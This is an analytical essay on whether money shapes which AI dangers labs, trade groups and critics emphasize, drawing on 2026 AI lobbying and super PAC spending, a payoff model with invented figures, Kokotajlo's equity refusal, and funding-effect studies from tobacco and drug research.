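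Most of this fits the view that companies which profit from AI resist official recognition of its dangers. But support also came more easily as the bills became cheaper to obey. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum penalty in about eight minutes. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and other labs already followed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI expressed support for RAISE when Hochul signed it. By then the act largely matched California's law, and even Tech:NYC (2025), one of the trade groups through which Meta had opposed the act, called the alignment "a positive step".

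Anthropic also made a version of this section's argument in its letter, writing that without a law, competition could push labs to cut back their safety work and publish less about it. SB 53 also changes the incentive to play danger down, because it forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

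The campaign against SB 53 shows that lobbyists can oppose a bill without denying that AI is dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third trade association complained in a letter that the bill covered only large developers and so ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. A year earlier, NetChoice had called such harms theoretical. NetChoice did not sign the SB 53 letter, so no group necessarily changed its mind, but the danger was presented as greater where that helped the argument.

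### Who pays for the election campaigns

Companies and investors have also put money into elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his firm's co-founder, Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Those four people supplied 99% of the total. In an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished, Leading the Future claimed $125 million by the end of 2025, but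 NOTUS found only $50.3 million in its federal filing for that year. One of its affiliates does not have to disclose donors, which may account for some of the gap.

On the other side, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's July gift brought the total to at least $100 million, $40 million of it from the company. Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections, but the super PACs tied to the nonprofit have other donors. Amodei gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that the Public First PAC raised in the second quarter.

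The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Stan counts more than $8.1 million spent by Leading the Future against him and about $15 million spent by Public First for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

These sums are some evidence against the idea that labs spread fear to get regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and some of its investors would gain if heavy rules kept out smaller rivals, yet they paid to prevent such rules. OpenAI says that it has not donated to any super PAC and that Brockman acted in a personal capacity, but Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, advised on setting up the network.

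But the sums also count against the idea that money always rewards reassurance. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, yet their leaders funded opposite sides. So did people within OpenAI, whose employees were among the donors to safety committees, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A lab depends on researchers who could work elsewhere, so lobbying against regulation can hurt it if they object. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes this to pressure from OpenAI employees. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter and ended the elections with just over $20 million.

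### Warning in public, lobbying in private

All of this lobbying is consistent with the view that warnings are profitable. A company can talk about distant catastrophe in speeches, where it attracts attention and investment, and then work quietly against any rule that would bind it. Suppose a warning brings a lab $100 million in extra investment but would also lead to a law costing it $300 million. If the lab stops the law with $20 million of lobbying, it comes out $80 million ahead by doing both. Opposition to a bill therefore shows that the bill would be expensive, but it doesn't show that the warning lost the company money.

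Altman's behavior in 2023 seems to largely fit this view. In May he urged Congress to regulate AI, but he also lobbied in the European Union and threatened to pull OpenAI out if the rules there became too onerous, though he quickly withdrew the threat. In November he said on a panel that "current models are fine" and that heavy regulation would probably be unnecessary for the next couple of generations.

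A researcher could test the two explanations by counting a company's warnings each month around the three state bills. If warnings lose money, the company should warn less as a binding bill approaches a vote, and less to customers and legislators, who might act on the warnings. If lobbying removes that cost, the rate of warnings should stay the same. Altman did not mention extinction to the Senate, which fits the first explanation, but he signed the extinction statement the same month, which does not.

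Private letters may also show whether a lab plays danger down. A lab that tells the public its product could end civilization, but tells a governor that such harms are theoretical, can't believe both. OpenAI's recorded objections to SB 1047 concern innovation and don't address the danger. A trade group, however, can call the harms theoretical without any member company having to sign the statement.

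Internal records would be even better evidence, but they rarely become public. Humanloop, a company that made tools for AI developers, offered a glimpse in May 2023 when it published a summary of a conversation with Altman. According to the summary, he wanted regulation of future models but thought that regulating or banning existing ones would be a big mistake. Humanloop later took the summary down at OpenAI's request. OpenAI evidently disliked the publicity, but Altman said much the same thing on stage six months later.

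## The view that each organization stresses the danger its product answers

On this view, financial stakes mostly affect which AI danger an organization chooses to emphasize. A firm that detects fake voices has good reason to publicize fake voices and no financial reason to bring up extinction. Drug companies have similarly promoted awareness of the disorders their drugs treat. People who argue over whether warnings about AI do more to attract investors or regulators tend to consider only how much alarm a company raises, though a company can publicize one danger and say nothing about another.

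Nobody can worry about every danger, so people have to choose. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why people guard against some dangers and treat others as secondary. In one of their cases, as retold in the New York Review of Books, a people in Zaire suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry. A culture can arrive at such a list without anyone selling protection against the dangers on it. Anyone who thinks money shapes the list of AI dangers therefore has to say which dangers money in particular would put there.

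### Adding up the payoff

A small model makes the view more precise. For each danger, an organization's payoff from stressing it is S + R − C:

- S is what the organization earns because people believe in the danger. It may sell a remedy, or the danger may make its product look powerful.
- R is what it gains from rules that burden its rivals more than itself, like the bootleggers in Yandle's story.
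- C is what the warning costs it through regulation, lawsuits and lost trust.

There is little evidence that companies use AI policy against competitors. Only three of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 discussed this. One of them, a think tank executive, said that AI developers were not yet trying to create barriers for competitors because they had not managed to commercialize their products, which they have since done. A former congressional staffer said that even without a very burdensome rule, a large company could gain an advantage by asking for a law that matches what it already does, so that it pays little extra while its competitors have to catch up.

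The model also has to include a limit on attention, because otherwise an organization could stress every danger with a positive payoff. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for, since news media and other public arenas have limited "carrying capacities". An organization that can draw attention to only one danger will choose the one with the highest total payoff.

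The table shows this calculation for four imaginary organizations. Each cell gives S + R − C in millions of dollars a year, and all the numbers are invented. Bold marks each organization's highest total.

| Danger | Lab | Chip seller | Defense firm | Token project that scans eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 60 + 30 − 50 = **40** | 10 + 0 − 80 = −70 | 5 + 0 − 30 = −25 | 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 |
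| China getting ahead | 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 | 70 + 0 − 90 = −20 | 80 + 5 − 5 = **80** | 0 + 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Bots and impersonation | 5 + 0 − 40 = −35 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 60 + 10 − 20 = **50** |
| Concentration of power | 0 + 0 − 45 = −45 | 50 + 0 − 15 = **35** | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | 25 + 5 − 10 = 20 |

The lab loses money by talking about bots because its own models write the fake posts. The chip seller avoids talking about loss of control because a frightened government might cap the size of models, and smaller models need fewer chips. Fear of China brings it orders for data centers at home, but also leads to export bans that cost it more. It does better by warning countries not to depend on a few foreign companies for their AI, since a country that agrees will want its own chips. The danger the token project stresses also has a drawback for it, because its eye scans attract privacy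 regulators.

Suppose the lab wins a defense contract, and fear of China helps to get it renewed. If that adds 25 to S, the lab's total for China rises from 30 to 55, passing the 40 for loss of control, even though nobody at the lab has learned anything new about either danger.

C should include only the losses that a further warning could cause. Once the government has banned all chip sales to China, the chip seller can't lose those sales by warning about China again. If C therefore falls from 90 to 20, the total for China rises from −20 to 50, and China becomes the danger to stress. This works only if the company has given up on reversing the ban. Otherwise, warning about China still hurts its chance of getting those customers back.

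Real organizations seldom talk about only one danger. To include this in the model, suppose that repetition gets stale: the totals are what a first campaign on each danger earns, and each repeat earns half as much as the one before. With room for three campaigns, the lab would originally run two on loss of control, earning 40 and 20, and one on China, earning 30. After the defense contract, it would run two on China and one on loss of control. Its emphasis on loss of control would therefore fall from two thirds to one third. A researcher could look for such a shift in a lab's public statements.

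### Audiences who know about the money

So far, people in the model believe what they hear. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) consider an expert who can make any claim without penalty and whose bias the audience knows. One of their examples is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. The network gains when either looks worse, but four times as much from the first.

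Suppose each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, so the audience initially estimates both at 0.5. Because the audience expects the network to favor the first scandal, playing that one up raises its estimate only to about 0.56 and lowers the second's to 0.26. Playing up the second raises its estimate to 0.74 and lowers the first's to 0.44. If the first scandal counts four times as much as the second, the gain and the loss cancel out in both cases. The network then has no reason to lie about which scandal is worse, and ends up exactly as well off as if it had kept quiet.

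Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a speaker whose bias is known still gains overall if it prefers one strong impression to several middling ones. A shop with two products has this preference because the customer needs to like only one of them.

For AI, this suggests that an organization would gain more from stressing its favored danger when the audience misjudges its stake. Most people can see why a company that scans eyes would talk about bots, and they can discount what it says. Discounting a lab's warnings about loss of control by the right amount is much harder, because informed critics disagree about whether those warnings make or lose the lab money.

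Competitors matter too. Dragu and Fan, in *The politics of polarization*, find in a model of elections that parties gain nothing by promoting issues on which they take the same position. By analogy, two labs with identical safeguards could not win customers from each other by stressing loss of control, because neither would look safer. Aragonès, Castanheira and Giani (2015), in *Electoral Competition through Issue Selection*, start from the worry that parties may neglect the problems they intend to keep quiet about. Castanheira (2012), an earlier version under the same title, reports that the opposite can happen when campaigns strongly affect which issues voters care about. Parties may then have to invest more in every issue, including the ones they would rather not mention. By analogy, a company that keeps quiet about fraud might still have to spend money to prevent it, though neither election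 model includes data on companies.

### A test on cybersecurity companies

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, tested a similar idea on companies that track hackers. These companies publish free reports on hacking operations and sell more detailed reports and protection. A dramatic account of an attack on a ministry advertises the company's skill to other ministries. Activists, journalists and charities can rarely afford the products, so Maschmeyer and colleagues expected the companies to say little about attacks on these groups.

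"A Tale of Two Cybers" examines 629 commercial cybersecurity reports from 2009 to 2018, along with 71 from independent research centers, and states what result would count against each of its hypotheses. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Eight tracked targeted attacks with commercial spyware, although Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018. When the companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. Independent researchers attributed more of the attacks they studied to other governments, including Ethiopia's and Mexico's.

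The 13% is hard to interpret because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. The hypothesis would also have clearly failed only if a majority of reports had discussed such attacks. Comparing the targets of one hacking group, APT28, with the reports about it gives more convincing evidence. US prosecutors tie APT28 to Russian military intelligence. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one phishing campaign linked to the group and 36% in another that the company SecureWorks examined. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

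Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule out rival explanations. Cybersecurity Dive reported one such explanation, that a company may just be concentrating on its core mission and the area it knows. A company that has spent ten years protecting banks will notice attacks on banks, whether or not it is advertising to them.

If the view is right about companies that sell protection, it should also apply to nonprofits that depend on grants. Deibert fits the pattern: he directs Citizen Lab, which specializes in threats to civil society, and the study's funders included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. The study does acknowledge that independent reports are biased toward threats to civil society.

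### Predictions before statements

The main objection to the view is that anyone can read an organization's statement about risk and then invent a financial motive for it. In April, Olson (2026) observed in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that Sam Altman had spoken of existential risk in 2023, but that he and other executives had since shifted to talking about AI destroying jobs. Olson thought fear was the sales pitch in both cases. In October, however, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) described the labs' warnings of existential danger as more dire than ever.

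One can easily fit the model to all of this by saying that warnings of extinction made the product sound powerful in 2023, that warnings of job losses led employers to think it could replace staff, and that by October the labs wanted rules that would hurt their rivals. If the labs had gone silent instead, one could say that C had risen. Alexander, who rejects all such explanations, points out that different critics attribute the same warnings to different motives.

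Political scientists have had the same argument about rational choice theory, which explains political behavior by assuming that people pursue their own goals efficiently. Johnson (1996) quotes Donald Green and Ian Shapiro's complaint that the theorists often ignore facts that don't fit or respond with "post hoc alterations" to the theory, and he grants that their criticism has "a kernel of truth". In *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, Shapiro doubted that practitioners could say what forty years of this work had taught them about politics.

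The best reply is to write down the predictions before counting any statements. The predictions below follow from the payoff model, and each could turn out wrong.

| Organization | Should stress | Should stay quiet about | What should change with the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Loss of control and misuse, mainly by future models | Present harms from products it already sells; its own concentration of power | After a large defense contract, more about China |
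| Chip maker or cloud company | Dependence on a few foreign AI suppliers | Loss of control; China, while export limits are undecided | If it gives up on the Chinese market, more about China |
| Defense firm | China getting ahead | Its own systems acting outside human control | If civilian sales outgrow military ones, less about China |
| Token project | Whatever the token is meant to counter, such as bots or concentrated power | Harms from its own service, such as loss of privacy | If the token gets a new use, more about the danger that use addresses |
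| Donation-funded nonprofit | The danger its largest donors worry about | Dangers from companies its donors own | If the main donor changes, a move toward the new donor's concern |

There is already some evidence of organizations staying silent about certain dangers. The AI ethics researcher who complained to Wei and colleagues that police and military uses go ignored added that AI companies "toss up their hands" and say such uses have nothing to do with them. But organizations can also be silent out of ignorance, and one with little expertise in a danger may sensibly leave it to others.

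Changes in funding are a better test, because an organization's expertise doesn't change on the day it signs a contract. They also reduce the problem of hindsight, because a researcher in late 2026 already knows roughly what defense firms say about China, but not what a particular lab will say after its next contract.

A researcher also needs a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab devotes 10% of its statements about danger to China in the year before a defense contract and 30% in the year after. If labs without such contracts went from 10% to 25% over the same period, most of the rise probably came from the news, leaving about five percentage points that the contract could explain. A lab that wants a contract may also begin warning about China while it is still bidding, and a count that starts on the day of the award would miss that change.

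## The view that belief came first and the money followed

Some of the people who now run AI labs were warning about AI years before they had a model to sell. Income they received later can't have caused a belief they already held. On this account, people who expected AI to be enormously important, and feared it for that reason, went on to found labs, work in them or donate to safety charities. Funding would then be correlated with which risks people emphasize, even if money had not changed what anyone said.

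### What founders said before they had labs

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has the longest record. He told TIME that more than two decades ago he first estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He would also bring up the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can, to see how people reacted, and many found the subject "completely bonkers". NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that he repeated the forecast in a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong and talked candidly about the dangers. DeepMind was then a year old, and Google had not yet bought it. Legg therefore had a company to fund, but a topic that many people found absurd was not an obvious way to raise money.

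Elon Musk called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "our greatest existential threat", and *Superintelligence FAQ* records that he gave $10 million of his own money to study it. The gift went to the Future of Life Institute, which passed it on to researchers. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two established research groups in the field at about $1 million each, so the gift could have paid for both for about five years.

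Sam Altman's case supports this view less clearly. When he published his warning about superhuman machine intelligence in February 2015, he ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. A second post asked governments to monitor the groups closest to building such a machine and to require safeguards, such as developing it on computers with no outside connection. But Altman also wanted plenty of public research funding for groups that complied, and OpenAI, which he co-founded that December, would presumably have qualified. In June 2015 he predicted that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By then he had invested in a company doing AI safety research (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). Altman had something to gain from alarm in 2015, though much less than he did later.

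OpenAI started as a nonprofit that promised to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay published the month OpenAI was founded, compared this approach to mailing every household instructions for building an atomic bomb. The early argument was about how to handle the danger of AI, and critics thought OpenAI was taking it too lightly.

In his February posts, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei. That was six years before Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, after disagreements over OpenAI's direction. Amodei's interest in the danger therefore predates his Anthropic shares. The departure is weaker evidence that belief came first, because the founders didn't give up earning money from AI and a reputation for caution helped to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

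Fear and ambition might go together in these people because someone who thinks AI will be the most powerful technology in history, and not just a modest improvement on search engines, has reason both to fear it and to want to build it. An unnamed lab employee told Obsolete about discussing extinction risk in private with "basically everyone relevant", and said the concern was usually genuine. The employee probably has a financial stake too, but had little to gain from reassuring one journalist anonymously.

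### Warnings from people outside the labs

Some people with nothing to sell also worry about extinction, which suggests that the concern is not only a sales technique. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI, did not go to work for a big technology company, and in 2023 he became one of the most prominent people warning of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the method, left Google in May 2023 and said he did so to be able to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google.

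Neither man is entirely free of self-interest. Their warnings brought them both a great deal of attention, and people who leave a company can keep their shares in it. But both men built their reputations on the technology they were warning about, and it can't have been pleasant to conclude that their life's work might be a disaster. Their warnings make it harder to believe that the labs invented the danger, though they don't show why any particular lab executive talks about it.

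### Statements that cost the speaker

Executives can also give evidence of their sincerity by making statements that cost them something. Suppose a warning costs the speaker c, and being heard is worth s to someone who believes the warning and f to someone who is faking it. If c is below both s and f, both speak, and a listener can't tell them apart. If c is above f but below s, only the believer speaks. For example, a faker who would gain $50,000 from a warning won't pay $2 million to make it, but a person who thinks lives depend on it might.

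Daniel Kokotajlo's case comes close to this. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticizing the company, or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, with about $2 million at stake according to TIME. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing the equity would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

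Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). His refusal to sign is still just as informative, because he expected to lose the equity at the time.

A refusal is weaker evidence of belief if other gains offset the loss. In the same discussion, simeon_c asked whether funders of AI safety work could repay some of what Kokotajlo had given up. The suggestion came too late to affect his decision, but if funders made a habit of it, later refusals would cost less and so be weaker evidence. Another participant argued that signing an agreement like the one he refused should probably disqualify a person from leading anything in AI safety. Kokotajlo now leads a nonprofit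 in the field, so his refusal may have helped his career, though it is hard to believe he expected that to be worth $2 million.

Kokotajlo's refusal shows how much he valued the freedom to criticize OpenAI. He wrote that he wanted to keep that freedom but was not yet sure what he wanted to say. His specific warnings came later. They were about catastrophe and about power concentrating in the hands of whoever controls AI, and he gave up much less to make them.

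Other apparent sacrifices are harder to interpret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested but still has equity in OpenAI. In July 2026 Andrew Ho, who had just left OpenAI, posted that the frontier labs were overvalued, although he had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he could not yet sell. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, described him as talking against his own interest, but if his posts had lowered OpenAI's value by 0.1%, he would have lost only $700. He was also starting a company to sell labs training data for the judgment-heavy work that he says their models do badly, so expressing doubts about the models also promoted his business.

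### Sincere people whom somebody else selected

Even if every lab founder is sincere, selection by investors can mislead the public. For example, if 20 of 100 would-be founders are afraid of AI, and investors fund eight of those 20 and eight of the other 80, then half of the funded founders are afraid, compared with a fifth of the original group. A listener who takes the funded founders as a sample of informed opinion will overestimate how common the fear is.

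Selection continues after a lab is founded, and may then work in the other direction. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's statement that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left in the several months up to August 2024. When worried people leave, those who stay are less worried on average, even if none of them has changed their mind. The company's statements may become more reassuring while outside criticism grows. It isn't obvious whether investors' choices or employees' departures have the larger effect, and early quotations from founders can't settle the question, because they come only from people whose labs succeeded.

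### Sincere people who reason toward what pays

The other reply accepts that the founders were sincere at first but doubts that they have remained good judges of the evidence. People can persuade themselves of what suits them without noticing. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, applies this to AI developers and quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair on the difficulty of getting a man to understand something when "his salary depends upon his not understanding it". Developers' salaries are now very large. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. (Altman has no equity in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000.)

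Bargaining experiments show how quickly a stake can change a person's judgment. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) randomly paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew the other had too. Each then predicted what a real judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned money or points toward a grade for a close guess. Afterward they had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. Their results counted toward their grade in a negotiation class.

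In 26 pairs, plaintiffs' predictions of the judge's award averaged $21,783 more than defendants', even though everyone had a reason to predict accurately. The gap was more than two thirds of the actual award, $30,560, and nine of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, Babcock and colleagues first had each student list the weaknesses of their own case. The gap in that group was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero with so few pairs, and only one pair failed to settle.

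In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues warned participants about the bias, but the warning did not help. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. People who accuse their opponents in the AI debate of letting money shape their views may be making the same mistake.

An earlier version of the experiment bears more directly on whether belief or money came first. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes how some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, while others read it and made their predictions first, then learned their side just before negotiating. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start did fail to settle more often. When Hippel and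 Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, they found an effect in the same direction, but so much smaller that their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the data, favored no effect. They still judged the replication a success, partly because self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the effect they saw.

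Other research supports the general finding. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2019) reports experiments with over 4,200 people in which those with a selfish motive made mistakes that looked like ordinary confusion. Most or all of these mistakes disappeared when the motive was removed. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier studies which found that lawyers and law students are also prone to self-serving judgments when they represent a side. None of these experiments involved AI or lasted for years, and a lab founder faces far more public criticism than a student does.

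If the order of events matters here as it did in Babcock's experiments, money probably didn't shape Legg's or Altman's original fear of AI, because they formed it when they had little at stake. It is more likely to have shaped their later judgments, such as whether a new model is safe to release or whether a rival is catching up, because they made those once they had a great deal to lose. Someone who fears AI could also campaign for a ban, study the problem at a university, or build the technology first and try to do it carefully. The founders chose the last of these, which was also the one that could make them rich. They may have been right, but self-interest could have influenced this choice more easily than any other step in their reasoning.

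The same applies to beliefs about how soon AI will improve itself. Ho told Roytburg that most investors and his colleagues at OpenAI were comfortable with the labs' enormous spending because they expected AI to start designing better versions of itself. That belief is a main reason to fear losing control of AI, and it also justifies the share price. An employee who holds it can be sincerely frightened and still have a financial reason not to examine it too closely.

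### How far a warning should move a listener

Most people can't investigate AI themselves, so they have to decide how much weight to give other people's warnings. The weight a warning deserves depends on how often the speaker would give it if the danger were real and how often they would give it if it weren't.

In this example, which uses invented rates, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be real and 900 would not. A speaker who profits from alarm warns about 90% of the real ones and 60% of the others, which makes 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%. The table repeats the calculation for two other speakers, also with invented rates.

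| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's estimate after a warning | Estimate if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Has no stake | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Paid to reassure | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |

Of the three speakers, the one paid to reassure gives the most persuasive warnings. This speaker keeps quiet about half of the real dangers but almost never gives a false warning. A warning's persuasiveness depends on how many times more likely the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. That ratio is 25 for this speaker and 1.5 for the one who profits from alarm. A statement that harms the speaker's own interests is persuasive for the same reason, because the harm discourages false warnings more than true ones.

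Someone who thinks a lab's warnings attract investors will put the lab in the first row, and someone who thinks they invite regulation will put it in the last. Even if these two listeners agree about everything else, the first will give the same warning a 14% chance of being true and the second will give it 74%. A listener who considers both rows equally likely should put the chance at about 20%, much closer to the lower figure, because most of the false warnings would come from speakers who profit from alarm.

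How the speakers were selected also matters. If ten independent speakers from the first row all warned of the danger, the listener's estimate would rise from 10% to about 86%. But if investors had picked those ten because they were the kind of people who give warnings, all ten would have warned whether or not the danger was real, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

### Testimony, arguments and data

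These calculations apply when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on, but a listener can examine an argument directly. In 2015 Altman argued that a machine would not need to hate people to wipe them out. It might have another goal and use up resources that people need, much as we wash our hands without ill will toward bacteria. The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone can build such a machine and whether its builders can give it the right goal. Altman's finances have no bearing on either question, so the argument could be right even if he made it purely for money.

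Data falls in between. When Anthropic reports that its Mythos model has found a flaw in a piece of software, the people who maintain that software can check whether the flaw exists. They can't check which tests Anthropic ran and left out of its report, so they have to trust the company about that. Conflicts of interest are "not discrediting" by themselves, to adapt a phrase from Obsolete, but they are a good reason to ask for the unpublished results. It would also be worth asking a lab to write down the weakest points in its own case, since that worked on the MBA students.

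## What tobacco and drug research shows about money and emphasis

There is better evidence on whether money sways experts in medicine than in AI, because medical researchers can compare many studies of the same product paid for by different sponsors. They have found that sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that favor the sponsor, a pattern called the funding effect. Most of this research is about whether a sponsor's money changes the conclusions about a single product. In a few cases, money affected which of several dangers the public heard about, which is closer to the choice AI organizations face.

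### How large the funding effect is

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on whether passive smoking (breathing other people's cigarette smoke) is harmful. Review articles summarize existing research, so the reviewers had broadly the same evidence to work from. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The gap remained when Barnes and Bero accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed.

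Selection could explain this gap as easily as influence. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It reports that lawyers rather than scientists usually decided which proposals the tobacco industry's research council would fund, and that they refused any that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Lawyers also looked for academics who already sympathized with the industry. Some of the 29 reviewers may have doubted the harm of passive smoking before anybody paid them.

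The effect in drug research is much smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers on it. Together those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked if its manufacturer sponsored them (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

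Lundh and colleagues also looked for common flaws in how the studies were run, such as problems with how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies were no worse on most of these, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. A reader who checked only for these flaws would miss the bias.

Only four papers had examined whether sponsors' studies also make products look safer, the result that would matter most for AI. The pooled ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large effect, no effect or a modest effect in the opposite direction.

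These averages still don't separate influence from selection, because a company may mostly run trials of drugs it has good reason to think work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that somebody else paid for.

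In trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug beat the alternatives by an average of 0.35 standard deviations when its maker was not involved. When its maker sponsored the trial, the same drug beat the same alternatives by 0.52, or 49% more. It was the best drug in its trial 67% of the time with sponsorship and 39% without. Most of the difference arose because sponsors tended to publish the trials that went well and leave the others unpublished. This is good evidence that funding influences reported results, although the money mostly affected which results doctors could read rather than how patients in the trials fared.

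### How money acts without false data

A sponsor can affect a study's message without anyone inventing data. It can influence which question, comparison and outcome the researchers choose, whether the study is published, and how the authors describe the findings.

Emphasis depends most on which questions get studied. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on how sponsors shape research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics that different funders supported and showed that industry favors research on things it can sell, which the University of Sydney (2018) described as common to many fields. Seven used internal company documents, which showed deliberate attempts to steer whole fields toward topics that suited the sponsors' legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

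Fabbri also studied projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% at highly processed food, as *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* recounts. Lack of exercise really is bad for people, and every one of those projects may have been sound. But somebody who learned about obesity only from them would hear four times as much about exercise as about processed food. (The percentages alone don't show how far this differs from what other funders support.)

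Companies also choose what to test a new drug against, and a placebo is easier to beat than a good rival drug. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, most industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A doctor could not learn from these trials whether a competitor's drug was better. Oostrom likewise found that companies pick weaker drugs to compare theirs with.

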